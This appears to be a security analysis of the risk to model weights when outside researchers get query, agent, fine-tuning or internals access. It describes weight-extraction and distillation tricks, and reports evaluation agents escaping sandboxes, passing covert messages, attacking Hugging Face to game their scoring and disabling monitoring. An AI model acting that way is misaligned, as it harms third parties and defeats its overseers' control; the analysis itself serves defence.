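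Each of these figures is the minimum amount of data needed to recover the model, so having less rules out recovery, but having more doesn't mean recovery is possible. No published method can recover the layers before the last one, even from twenty terabytes of scores. A researcher who sees only text cannot recover the full model from a billion tokens by any method, including ones not yet invented. If the researcher sees full scores, the amount of data no longer rules out recovery, and the developer relies on the lack of a method.

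How reassuring that is depends on the attacker. As a warning from outside AI, RAND cites COMP128-1, an algorithm that mobile phones once used to prove their identity to the network. Its designers meant it to keep its key secret, but attackers worked out the key by querying it repeatedly. That key was only 128 bits long, about 60 billion times smaller than a terabyte of weights. RAND also notes that IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, by 1974, when the US National Security Agency was already familiar with it. It was not publicly discovered until the late 1980s. A state agency might have a similar lead in extracting weights, which would help explain the score of 3 for OC5.

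### Distillation at industrial scale

The counting argument does not apply to distillation, because a distiller trains a second model, the "student", to imitate the original and doesn't need the original's weights. The student has already been trained on language, so the distiller needs only enough examples to teach it particular skills. RAND's study covers this kind of mimicry as well as weight theft. The distiller has to supply a capable student model, computers and engineers, and ends up with an imitation of the original model.

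The evidence on distillation has also changed more since RAND scored it than the evidence on any other attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying the abilities of its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it said had generated over 16 million exchanges (prompts with their answers). It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

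The volumes then rose. In June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic told two US senators that actors linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, through almost 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five:

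| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

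Most of these companies used resellers who open accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen keys. Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training.

Anthropic competes with these companies and has long argued for limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in making this accusation. But it is not the only accuser. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory, lists six companies that took billions of tokens from the models of several American developers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Some details must be wrong, because the agencies date DeepSeek's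 campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, among its targets. The broad finding doesn't depend on those dates.

RAND gave distillation a score of 2 for OC3 and OC4, which means a 20 to 40 per cent chance. The evidence from 2026 makes that look too low for a well-funded company. It is less relevant to amateurs, who could neither pay for millions of exchanges nor train a large model on them. SL3, which is meant to stop industrial espionage among other things, still seems the right level at which to start the defences.

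### What a researcher's account would add for a distiller

A billion tokens of research use make a million exchanges at about a thousand tokens each, a rate that roughly fits the agencies' "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". Alibaba's campaign was about 150 times as large, but DeepSeek's first campaign and Xiaomi's each had fewer than a million exchanges. A billion-token allowance, which returns 0.2 per cent of the weights' volume, would therefore be enough for a modest distillation campaign. Anthropic also reports that distillation brought significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. The student model could also gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that hardly touched on either subject.

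A researcher's account may also show more than a customer's. Distillers work hard to get a model's written reasoning, because a student model learns more from the steps than from the result. Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and a coded reference to the full version. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another company tried over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Charnock and colleagues include the written reasoning even in AL1, so someone who took over such an account would not need these tricks.

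If customers can already use a model, a researcher is worth attacking only if their account offers more than a customer's, such as the model's full reasoning, detailed token probabilities or higher usage limits.

An unreleased model has no customers, so researchers may be the only people outside the developer's staff who can query it. This makes their accounts an obvious target for an outsider who wants access. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's first campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. With a stolen research account, a competitor could also start distilling a model weeks before its release.

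Nobody has reported such a case. All the attacks that Anthropic attributed to the seven companies targeted generally available models, and it saw no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. Restricted access may have kept distillers out, or they may not have tried because the public models were easier. Zhipu's behaviour points to the second explanation. The company set out to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, gave up because of the stronger safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival developer's model. If developers make their public models harder to distil, research accounts will become more attractive.

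### Limits on queries and output

In RAND's benchmarks, the main defences against extraction and distillation begin at SL3. The developer limits how many queries per second each set of credentials can make, watches for suspicious patterns, and blocks the queries or suspends the account. It monitors each user's combined activity over many short sessions and also looks for patterns across users, to catch an attacker with many false identities. At SL4 the developer slightly alters the outputs, for instance by adding noise to token probabilities. It also limits the total output of the machines that hold the weights, using hardware such as low-bandwidth cables. At SL5 the developer also keeps response times constant, so that delays reveal no information. RAND considers measures specific to AI less reliable than most of the others.

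RAND estimates that even at 100 tokens per second an attacker would probably need months to take all the weights. This is very cautious for plain text, because by the count above one account at that speed receives about 6 gigabytes a year and would need about 160 years to receive a terabyte. Months would be about right for a few hundred accounts working together, or for one account that receives several hundred bytes of scores with each token. Someone distilling the model needs far less than a terabyte and can spread the work over thousands of accounts, so a limit on each account is a weak defence unless the developer can tell which accounts belong together.

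A limit in bytes restricts access to token scores better than a limit in queries. As one option at SL3, RAND suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte of output for approved researchers who run their own code next to the weights. Applied to queries, the same quota would allow about 500 million tokens of text but only 5,000 tokens with full scores. At that rate, recovering the final layer in the earlier example would take more than two months. However, RAND's example figures are hard to reconcile. It proposes up to 50 such quotas but also a total limit of about 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. Fifty full quotas would total 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model.

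The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless for legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they had different users in mind. RAND's example for SL4 limits yearly output to 5 per cent of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, or roughly 800 tokens of text per second from one protected installation. A billion tokens of research would use 4 per cent of the year's allowance. A service with millions of customers would run out very quickly unless it spread them over a great many installations.

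Research access is harder to reconcile with the other defences. For sufficiently capable models, the SL3 benchmark rules out any separate interface that isn't subject to the usual limits or monitoring. An evaluation with a higher query cap and the filters switched off is close to such an interface, and the developer can justify it only by monitoring the account in some other way.

Automated detection may also mistake evaluators for distillers. Anthropic recognises distillers by large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at one ability, and an evaluator's test suite may look much the same. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. An evaluator flagged by mistake would publish wrong results without knowing it. The developer therefore has to exempt its researchers from altered answers, and anyone who takes over a researcher's account also gets the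 exemption.

### Stolen accounts

Stealing an account is much easier than extracting a model. RAND cites a criminal service that sells ready-made deceptive emails for $400 a month and can defeat common forms of two-step login. Hardware security keys, which RAND requires for sensitive access from SL2 up, resist these attacks. They don't help if a program logs in with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Researchers who run thousands of automated tests usually need an API key. RAND quotes an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved to the code-sharing site GitHub contain an unprotected secret such as a key or password.

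Criminals now search for such keys systematically. Anthropic describes one operator who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, decompiled them and scanned the code for secrets. The operator belonged to a loose group that also stole AI keys in several break-ins and used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Charnock and colleagues recommend 20 business days for an evaluation, so three weeks would cover most of one.

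A thief can also get a key by posing as a researcher, and protecting real researchers' keys does not prevent this. In February 2026 Anthropic said that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up organisations. It has since tightened its identity checks for all three.

The thief gains use of the model but not its weights. They can ask for help with an attack, perhaps with the filters off, or collect answers for distillation. The developer can see the traffic and cancel the key, whereas it cannot recall stolen weights. RAND excludes misuse of legitimate interfaces from its study, and it scores stolen credentials on the assumption that they bring the thief closer to the weights. A thief whose account can only send queries would still have to extract the model. A criminal gang has an over 80 per cent chance of deceiving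 somebody at an average company but at most a 20 per cent chance of extracting the model, so its chance of doing both is at most 20 per cent. At SL1 to SL3, an outdated server or a bribed employee is almost certainly an easier way to the weights.

The risk is greater if the account can do more than send queries. The same password may open a shared drive or an internal network, and if the model can run code, a prompt may trigger a harmful program. RAND also describes a combined attack in which a thief with an employee's credentials could reset the counters that limit a customer's queries, and then send enough queries to distill the model. A developer can prevent much of this by giving researchers accounts that work only for the model under test and by controlling the query limits from a separate system.

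Accounts that stay active after the work ends are an avoidable risk, since nobody is likely to notice unusual use of an account its owner has forgotten. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, developers remove permissions that people no longer need and disable guest accounts wherever possible. At SL3, nobody keeps standing access to sensitive systems, and permissions lapse unless someone renews them. RAND wrote these rules with employees in mind, but they suit outside researchers even better, because the developer knows an evaluation's end date when it issues the key.

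## Access to agents that run code on the developer's computers

When a model works as an agent, software around it runs the programs it writes, returns the results and lets the model choose the next step. Outside researchers use agents to test how well a model can hack or do research, and to run long experiments for them. This counts as black-box access, but the risk to the weights depends largely on whose computer runs the agent's programs.

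### Two places to run an agent's programs

The agent's tools can run on the researcher's own machines while the model stays on the developer's servers. The model sends each command as text, and the researcher's computer carries it out and returns the result as the next prompt. None of the agent's code runs on the developer's computers, so a thief who takes over the agent gains no more than they would from an ordinary query account. The researcher bears the new risk, because the agent might damage their systems or find the API key stored there.

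The other option is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, inside the developer's network. The developer can then supply the computing power, watch the agent and cut it off from the internet. OpenAI described its research sandboxes in an August 2026 technical report. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated workspace that could include a command line, a browser and a way to install software. Containers on one machine normally share its operating system's core, the kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, is harder to escape.

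Few sandboxes are completely sealed, because agents need software packages and sometimes web pages. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch packages through Artifactory, a third-party program that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory was connected to the internet.

### Prompt-triggered code execution

In prompt-triggered code execution, a request makes the system around the model run a harmful program. RAND's experts scored this attack 2 for amateurs, 3 for lone professionals and 4 for each of the three stronger classes of attacker. It is therefore a concern from SL1, and it is the AI-specific vector most accessible to weak attackers.

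The scores are probably too low for a researcher using an agent, or for a thief with the researcher's account. They date from 2024, when the typical target was an application like MathGPT, whose makers never meant customers to run their own code. An attacker first had to discover that this was possible. An agent service is meant to run code, so the researcher or thief can skip that step.

Code that an agent runs in a sandbox on the developer's network may bring a thief closer to the weights, depending on what else the sandbox can reach, while code that runs on a researcher's laptop does not.

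### From the sandbox to the weights

A thief who controls an agent in a sandbox must still take several steps to steal the weights. RAND lists the attack vectors and security measures below but does not match them to these steps, so the matching is an inference.

| Step | Matching RAND vectors | RAND measures in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Break out onto the machine underneath | Known flaws that nobody has patched; newly discovered flaws | Thorough basic security (SL2); a second independent layer of defence (SL3) |
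| Reach other machines and services | Faulty configuration; less secure ways of logging in | Fewer routes to the weights, and no third-party services with access to them (SL3) |
| Obtain stronger permissions | Exposed credentials; expanding illegitimate access | Removal of unneeded permissions (SL2); no standing access to sensitive systems (SL3) |
| Read the weights | Less secure extra copies | An interface that makes copying difficult (SL3); critical protections in hardware (SL4) |
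| Move them out | None specific to this step | Limits on the total output of the machines that hold the weights (SL4); no outside connection for weights not used in production (SL5) |

Flaws in the machine-learning software that serves the model could let an agent skip the first three steps. Without such a flaw, an agent has to complete most of the path, and until 2026 there was little public evidence on how far an agent could get.

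### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with an evaluation called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off its usual safety filters to measure the models' full ability. In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated".

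*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct what the agents did. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in the package service, using only the permissions they needed to install software. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing models and datasets.

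No human directed the attack, and the agents were not trying to steal anyone's weights. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but expected the scoring program to check how they had done it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to get around.

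According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and keys for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one container to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites Hugging Face's finding that the intruders accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

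### What the agents reached inside OpenAI

The agents' activity inside OpenAI matters more for weight theft, but there is less evidence about it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate it, because the terms of their work excluded it. The detailed account comes from OpenAI, which had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings.

On July 9, two agents independently took full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to reach the internet from there, so it reached it through the package service instead. Ten days later, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take over a machine beneath the package service. They gained administrator access to a research cluster, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as supporting the company's virtual machine environments.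 They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

The agents had therefore completed the first three steps in the table, at least for this part of the network. OpenAI says the activity did not affect customer data or how its products work, but it does not say whether the agents reached any model weights. It mentions weights only when describing its response. It locked down the weights of the model mainly responsible and of related models, moved them to restricted storage, and removed the copies from their original research locations. Several days into the lockdown, it found another version of the model still running and shut it down. A developer that has to search for copies of its weights during an emergency will find it hard to rule out that the fourth step also happened.

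Detection also lagged behind the agents. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In late May, an internal team had already noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. After an alert on June 27, the staff on call traced suspicious activity to the same evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it.

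OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning and estimates that the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. However, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, according to the state attorney general, OpenAI later disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

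Other developers have had the same problem as OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

### Why placement can matter more than depth

The July agents started with a command line and permission to install software, and gained administrator access to a research cluster without needing to see any model's internals. A researcher who reads activations through a narrow interface sees far more of the model but may have no way to run code on the developer's computers.

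Charnock and colleagues recommend letting evaluators switch off filters and test versions without safety training, which adds to the danger. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Evaluators who want to measure a model's full ability will often work without those safeguards. They also tend to set long, difficult tasks, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned. Of the tasks discussed there, 93 per cent were among the 22 per cent of tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

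A sandbox on another company's computers protects the weights better. During the July incident, an agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and took full control of the customer's container. Modal confirmed that its platform and the barriers between customers had not been breached. If a developer rented containers like this for outsiders' agents, an agent that took over its container would still have to break into the developer's network from outside.

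However, it would not protect anyone else. The agents used the Modal container as a base for attacking Hugging Face. If a model has strong hacking skills, a developer may reasonably refuse to let the tools run on a researcher's machine with an open internet connection. The developer could instead host the sandbox on a separate network that shares no services, passwords or administrators with the systems that hold weights. Hurel and colleagues' matrix marks theft as not applicable to this kind of access, but it would need a rating that depends on such choices.

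### Outsiders' agents and the developer's own

The agents in the July incident were OpenAI's own, and no outside researcher was involved in the attack. Developers run far more agents than any evaluator does, so the few that evaluators would add may hardly change the risk.

A rough calculation supports this, based on July 9, when two agents out of tens of thousands took over their host machines. If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one of the developer's own 20,000 agents does so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86.5 per cent. Adding 200 agents run by outsiders raises it to 86.7 per cent, so a developer whose staff already run agents on the same network as the weights would gain little by turning researchers away. If the developer has no other agents on that network, the 200 alone create a risk of about 2 per cent.

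The assumption of independence is the weak part. In July, agents shared passwords and working methods through the package service, and agents from a different model later regained administrator access with material earlier agents had left behind. On a shared network, an outsider's agent could inherit access the developer's own agents had opened. An outsider, or a thief using the outsider's account, could also tell an agent to look for weights, which nobody did in July. The model might refuse, as some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but a version without safety training is less likely to refuse.

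How much this access matters depends on the developer's security level. At SL1, RAND scores an amateur as more likely to succeed by deceiving an employee or finding an exposed password than by triggering code through a prompt. Routes such as deception and exposed passwords probably remain the easiest for most attackers at SL1 and SL2. An amateur who already controls an agent inside the network is the exception, because the agent supplies the skill the amateur lacks. RAND allows a lone professional several weeks for an operation, and the July agents took over much of Hugging Face's infrastructure in days.

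At SL3, a shared sandbox could easily become the weakest point in the developer's security. Employees work through an interface that makes copying difficult, but agents can look for a way around it day and night. SL3's two independent layers of defence are also hard to achieve if a shared service offers a way around the network controls, as one did in July. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and two separate layers of network isolation, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that such code can reach. A developer that applies these rules to its own agents has to apply them to outsiders' agents too, even when an evaluator's test suite needs a package or website that the rules block.

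## Fine-tuning access

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, so the developer's computers have to load the weights and change or add to them. Evaluators want this access because training can bring out abilities that prompts miss. Charnock and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on custom data gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. After tuning, the researcher queries the model, so fine-tuning access carries all the risks of query access. The additional risk depends on how much of the training the researcher controls and whether the result stays on the developer's servers.

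### Three forms of fine-tuning

The same word covers three quite different arrangements:

| Form | What the researcher sends | What runs on the provider's computers | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading data | Example prompts and answers | The provider's training program | Permission to query the tuned model |
| Choosing settings or rewards | Prompts, settings and a rule for scoring answers, sometimes written as code | The provider's training program and the scoring rule | Permission to query the tuned model; on some services, the trained weights |
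| Running one's own training code | A complete program | The researcher's program, with the weights within its reach | Whatever the provider lets the program output |

OpenAI has long sold fine-tuning on uploaded data but is now closing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. The software company Tessl reports that businesses can still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services. OpenAI's customers use a tuned model through the ordinary API. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, a reference guide, includes commands that grant and withdraw permission to use a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training.

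Reinforcement fine-tuning lets the customer decide what counts as a good answer. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the customer uploads prompts and a grader, which can be another model or the customer's own Python code. OpenAI's system samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* reports that the Python code runs in a sandbox with no internet connection. Microsoft says customers of its Azure cloud can choose only from ready-made graders, but can pause a job to inspect its checkpoints.

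The start-up Thinking Machines gives customers more control through its training service, Tinker (InfoQ, *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, October 2025). The customer writes the training loop, including the loss function, and runs it on an ordinary laptop. Each step of the loop sends an instruction to the company's servers, which hold the model and do the heavy computation. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the service's documentation, says that customers can download the trained weights. This reveals no secrets, because the service offers only open-weight models, whose weights are already public. Baseten has a similar service, also with downloads. A developer could use the same design for a closed model and leave out the download.

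None of these services lets an outsider run a whole training program next to a closed model's weights. But a developer's own researchers often work this way, and an outside researcher with a new training method may ask to do the same.

### Graders and loss functions

A grader needs only the text of an answer, so the provider can run it on a separate machine without access to the weights. It can do little harm there, even if its author is malicious. But a loss function is part of the training calculation, and some common ones read the weights directly, for instance to penalise large values.

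RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights through an interface that accepts any loss function and returns the result. In the simplest case, the engineer defines the loss as the value of a single weight, reads the result and repeats this for the next weight. This helps explain why Charnock and colleagues reserve custom loss functions for AL3.

RAND suggests a safer arrangement for SL3, with two narrow interfaces. The first takes an input from the researcher and returns the outputs of the model's final layer. On their own computer, the researcher calculates the loss and the gradients that show how those outputs should change. The second interface takes these gradients, passes them backwards through the model, and returns only the gradients with respect to the input. The researcher's code never runs alongside the weights. RAND would still reserve both interfaces for trusted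 researchers, because the returned values reveal some information about the model.

### The attacks that fine-tuning opens

RAND's experts scored three relevant vectors as follows:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | First level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL2 |
| Deliberately compromised machine-learning components | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
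| Faulty configuration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | SL1 |

RAND considers machine-learning software less secure than the software most engineers are used to, because the field moves quickly and relies on unaudited components. In January 2024 alone, researchers reported four critical flaws in MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects, and a flaw called LeftoverLocals in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most models. LeftoverLocals let one program read data that another had left in the chip's memory, possibly including model weights. It would matter most to a provider that runs several customers' training jobs on the same chips.

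RAND adds that attacks on this software may take less security expertise than usual but more knowledge of machine learning. Outside researchers have that knowledge, so the score of 1 for amateurs may be too low for a thief who is a machine-learning researcher or has recruited one.

Compromised components reach the developer through software that it or its researchers install. In one of RAND's examples, attackers replaced a component of a prerelease version of PyTorch, a widely used training library, with a malicious package that collected sensitive data from the machines that installed it. Uploading a file of example answers installs no such software, but a researcher's own training program may import dozens of packages, so an honest researcher can unknowingly introduce an attacker's code.

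The scores for faulty configuration hardly rise with the attacker's skill, probably because even a state agency cannot exploit a mistake the developer has not made. The damage can still be very large. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, 38 times the size of a one-terabyte model, through a link that gave more access than its creator intended. A fine-tuning service needs many access permissions, since each customer has to reach their own data and tuned model but nobody else's.

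Training also leaves checkpoints behind, which RAND lists among the less secure copies that a developer may forget it has.

### When customers' code reached other customers

In 2024, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz tested two platforms that run models for many customers. On one of them, Hugging Face, they uploaded their own model. Some model files can contain program code as well as numbers, and a server that loads such a file also runs the code. Wiz's code ran on Hugging Face's servers, and a weakness in how the company had configured them let it gain wider permissions. An attacker could have used those permissions to reach other customers' private models.

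Replicate's customers package a model with the software it needs, so the platform runs customers' code by design. Wiz found that an attacker could have used a malicious package to reach a queue carrying many customers' requests and results, and to read or change them. Both companies fixed the problems after Wiz reported them.

The Hugging Face finding is the closer parallel to weight theft because the attack put other people's private model weights within reach. The attack combined two vectors from the table: loading an unsafe file started it, and faulty configuration let it spread. An AI developer that accepts finished models or adapters from researchers runs the same risk as Hugging Face did. A developer that accepts only text examples avoids the risk from model files, though the software that reads the examples may also have flaws.

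Similar flaws have appeared since. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that an untrusted model file could run code even when loaded with an option meant to make it safe. They had already fixed the flaw in a newer version. In July 2025, Wiz reported that a malicious container could take control of a whole machine through a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets containers use the machine's GPUs. NVIDIA released a fix, and the following month it also fixed flaws in Triton, its software for serving models. Those flaws could have let a remote attacker take over a server and steal the models on it.

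The container flaw is the most worrying of these when researchers run their own training code. Training needs GPUs, so a provider that confines the code to a container would probably use NVIDIA's toolkit or something like it. The known Linux flaw that agents exploited at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that updating ordinary software slowly can be just as dangerous. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires critical security updates on production systems within seven days, while SL2 allows 21 days for security updates.

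### Adapters and merged models

Most of the services above train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that works together with the model's unchanged weights. According to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, Tinker's servers keep the base model, update only the adapter, and use both to generate text.

Suppose one layer of a model is a matrix **W** with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method Tinker uses, leaves **W** alone and trains two thin matrices. At rank 16, **B** has 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and **A** has 16 rows and 10,000 columns. The tuned layer is

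**W′** = **W** + **BA**

The adapter consists of **A** and **B**, which have 160,000 numbers each, or 320,000 in total. That is 0.32 per cent as many as **W** has.

A researcher who downloads the adapter gets **A** and **B** but not **W**. The adapter's shape reveals the width of the layer, and its values depend indirectly on the base model because training fitted them to it. But the adapter cannot produce text without **W**, and it is far too small to contain **W**.

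A provider can also do the addition and save **W′** as an ordinary model, which engineers call merging. The merged matrix again has 100 million numbers. Anyone who downloads a merged model can run it without the developer, and anyone who also has the adapter can subtract **BA** to recover the original weights, apart from small rounding errors. A provider that lets users export a merged version of a closed model therefore gives away the model's weights.

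The comparison changes if the researcher's own code produced the file. A model with a trillion one-byte weights could consist of 10,000 such matrices. Its adapter would have 3.2 billion numbers, or 6.4 gigabytes at two bytes each. A malicious training program could fill a file of that size with pieces of the base model and label it an adapter. Sixteen such files could hold just over 100 gigabytes, about a tenth of the model. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth. Loading and testing the file would probably expose a crude attempt, since a false adapter should ruin the model's answers, but a careful thief might hide the stolen numbers among real ones.

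On a service like Tinker, the provider's program writes the adapter, so a customer would first have to break into the servers to falsify it. The safest choice for a closed model is to keep every adapter on the developer's servers. Most researchers would lose little, because they need the base model to use the adapter anyway.

RAND's output limits would force the same choice. In one of its examples for SL3, a server accepts any code and data from authorised users but returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 per cent of a one-terabyte model. The 6.4-gigabyte adapter would take nearly two years to download, but training statistics and short test results would fit easily within the hourly limit.

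### Why tampering is the larger danger

Hurel and colleagues call write access to a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, the riskiest type of access overall, but they rate it only MED for theft. It has four HIGH ratings, for manipulating the model, bypassing its safeguards, turning it into a weapon and keeping unauthorised access over time. Read access to the internals has two HIGH ratings, including one for theft.

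These ratings are consistent because changing a model and stealing it are separate acts. Someone with fine-tuning access can train the model to answer dangerous requests, or to behave badly when its input contains a hidden signal, without having a copy of the weights. The theft that Hurel and colleagues have in mind here is of a model whose safety training is already gone. This is more harmful than stealing the original weights but hardly any easier, and a thief who stole the original weights could remove the safety training later.

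Hurel and colleagues also point out that manipulation lasts and affects everyone who uses the model afterwards, unlike a prompt that tricks the model for one session. This is true if the researcher can change the version that customers use, but it is much less of a problem if each researcher's changes sit in a separate adapter that only they can load. Sandboxed fine-tuning, which Hurel and colleagues recommend as a defense against safeguard bypasses, serves a similar purpose.

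Tampering can still help a thief indirectly. RAND notes that manipulating a model could be a step towards stealing weights if the developer relies on that model for security, such as detecting malicious network traffic. A researcher with fine-tuning access to such a model might train it not to flag the theft. Developers increasingly use their own models to monitor other models, so they need to keep versions tuned by outside researchers out of their monitoring systems.

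### Where fine-tuning becomes the weakest point

If the developer keeps the tuned model on its servers, uploading data is unlikely to be the easiest way to steal the weights at any level. At SL1 and SL2, phishing is much more likely to work. At SL3 and above, the main concern is how the developer stores the tuned models. A hundred complete tuned copies of a one-terabyte model take up 100 terabytes, and each is worth stealing. Storing them as adapters reduces the total to 640 gigabytes, and an adapter doesn't work without the base model. Adapters also make it far easier to keep weights in a few centrally managed locations, as SL3 requires.

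While thousands of companies can upload training data, a few researchers add almost nothing to the risk. That will change once OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service to customers. If it keeps a similar system solely for outside researchers, their access would account for all the risk from outside training data, including any flaws in the software that handles it.

Choosing settings or a ready-made grader adds little to this risk. A grader written as code could become the weakest point at SL3 if its sandbox shares a network or services with the training machines, as would an agent in the same position. The developer can avoid this by running the grader elsewhere and exchanging only answers and scores. A custom loss function needs more care because it gives the researcher a way to read the weights, bypassing SL3's restricted interface, unless the developer reviews each function or uses RAND's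 split arrangement.

Running one's own training code is the most dangerous of the three forms. One more person with this access adds little risk at SL2, as with the accounts that could open the weight files, but at SL3 a researcher whose program can read the weights and send out unlimited data is almost certainly the weakest point. RAND would allow such programs only for at most 100 people with a strict output limit, or for at most 50 on an isolated network. It also requires code that accesses the weights to use as little outside software as possible, and few research programs would meet that requirement without rewriting.

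Even with these limits, the researcher's code may remain the weakest point at SL4. The experts gave standard state operations a more than 80 per cent chance of succeeding with compromised machine-learning components, and a research program that imports many packages has many places to hide one. SL4 therefore moves the output limit into hardware, where malicious software cannot switch it off. A developer that cannot yet do this would be safer offering researchers at SL4 only the narrow interfaces, even though some training methods will not work through them.

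## Access to activations and gradients

Internals access, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It lets a researcher read the model's activations, which are one list of numbers per token at each layer, and its gradients, which can show how much a result would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. The researcher can often overwrite activations during a run as well. The weight files stay on the developer's servers, but activations and gradients depend directly on the weights, and a thief who collects enough of them may be able to calculate the weights.

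### Why evaluators want to see inside a model

Much of the argument for deeper access comes from a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, cite it for the finding that tests using only prompts and answers don't reliably detect jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) or backdoors (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular signal). *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares such tests to doing biology without a microscope.

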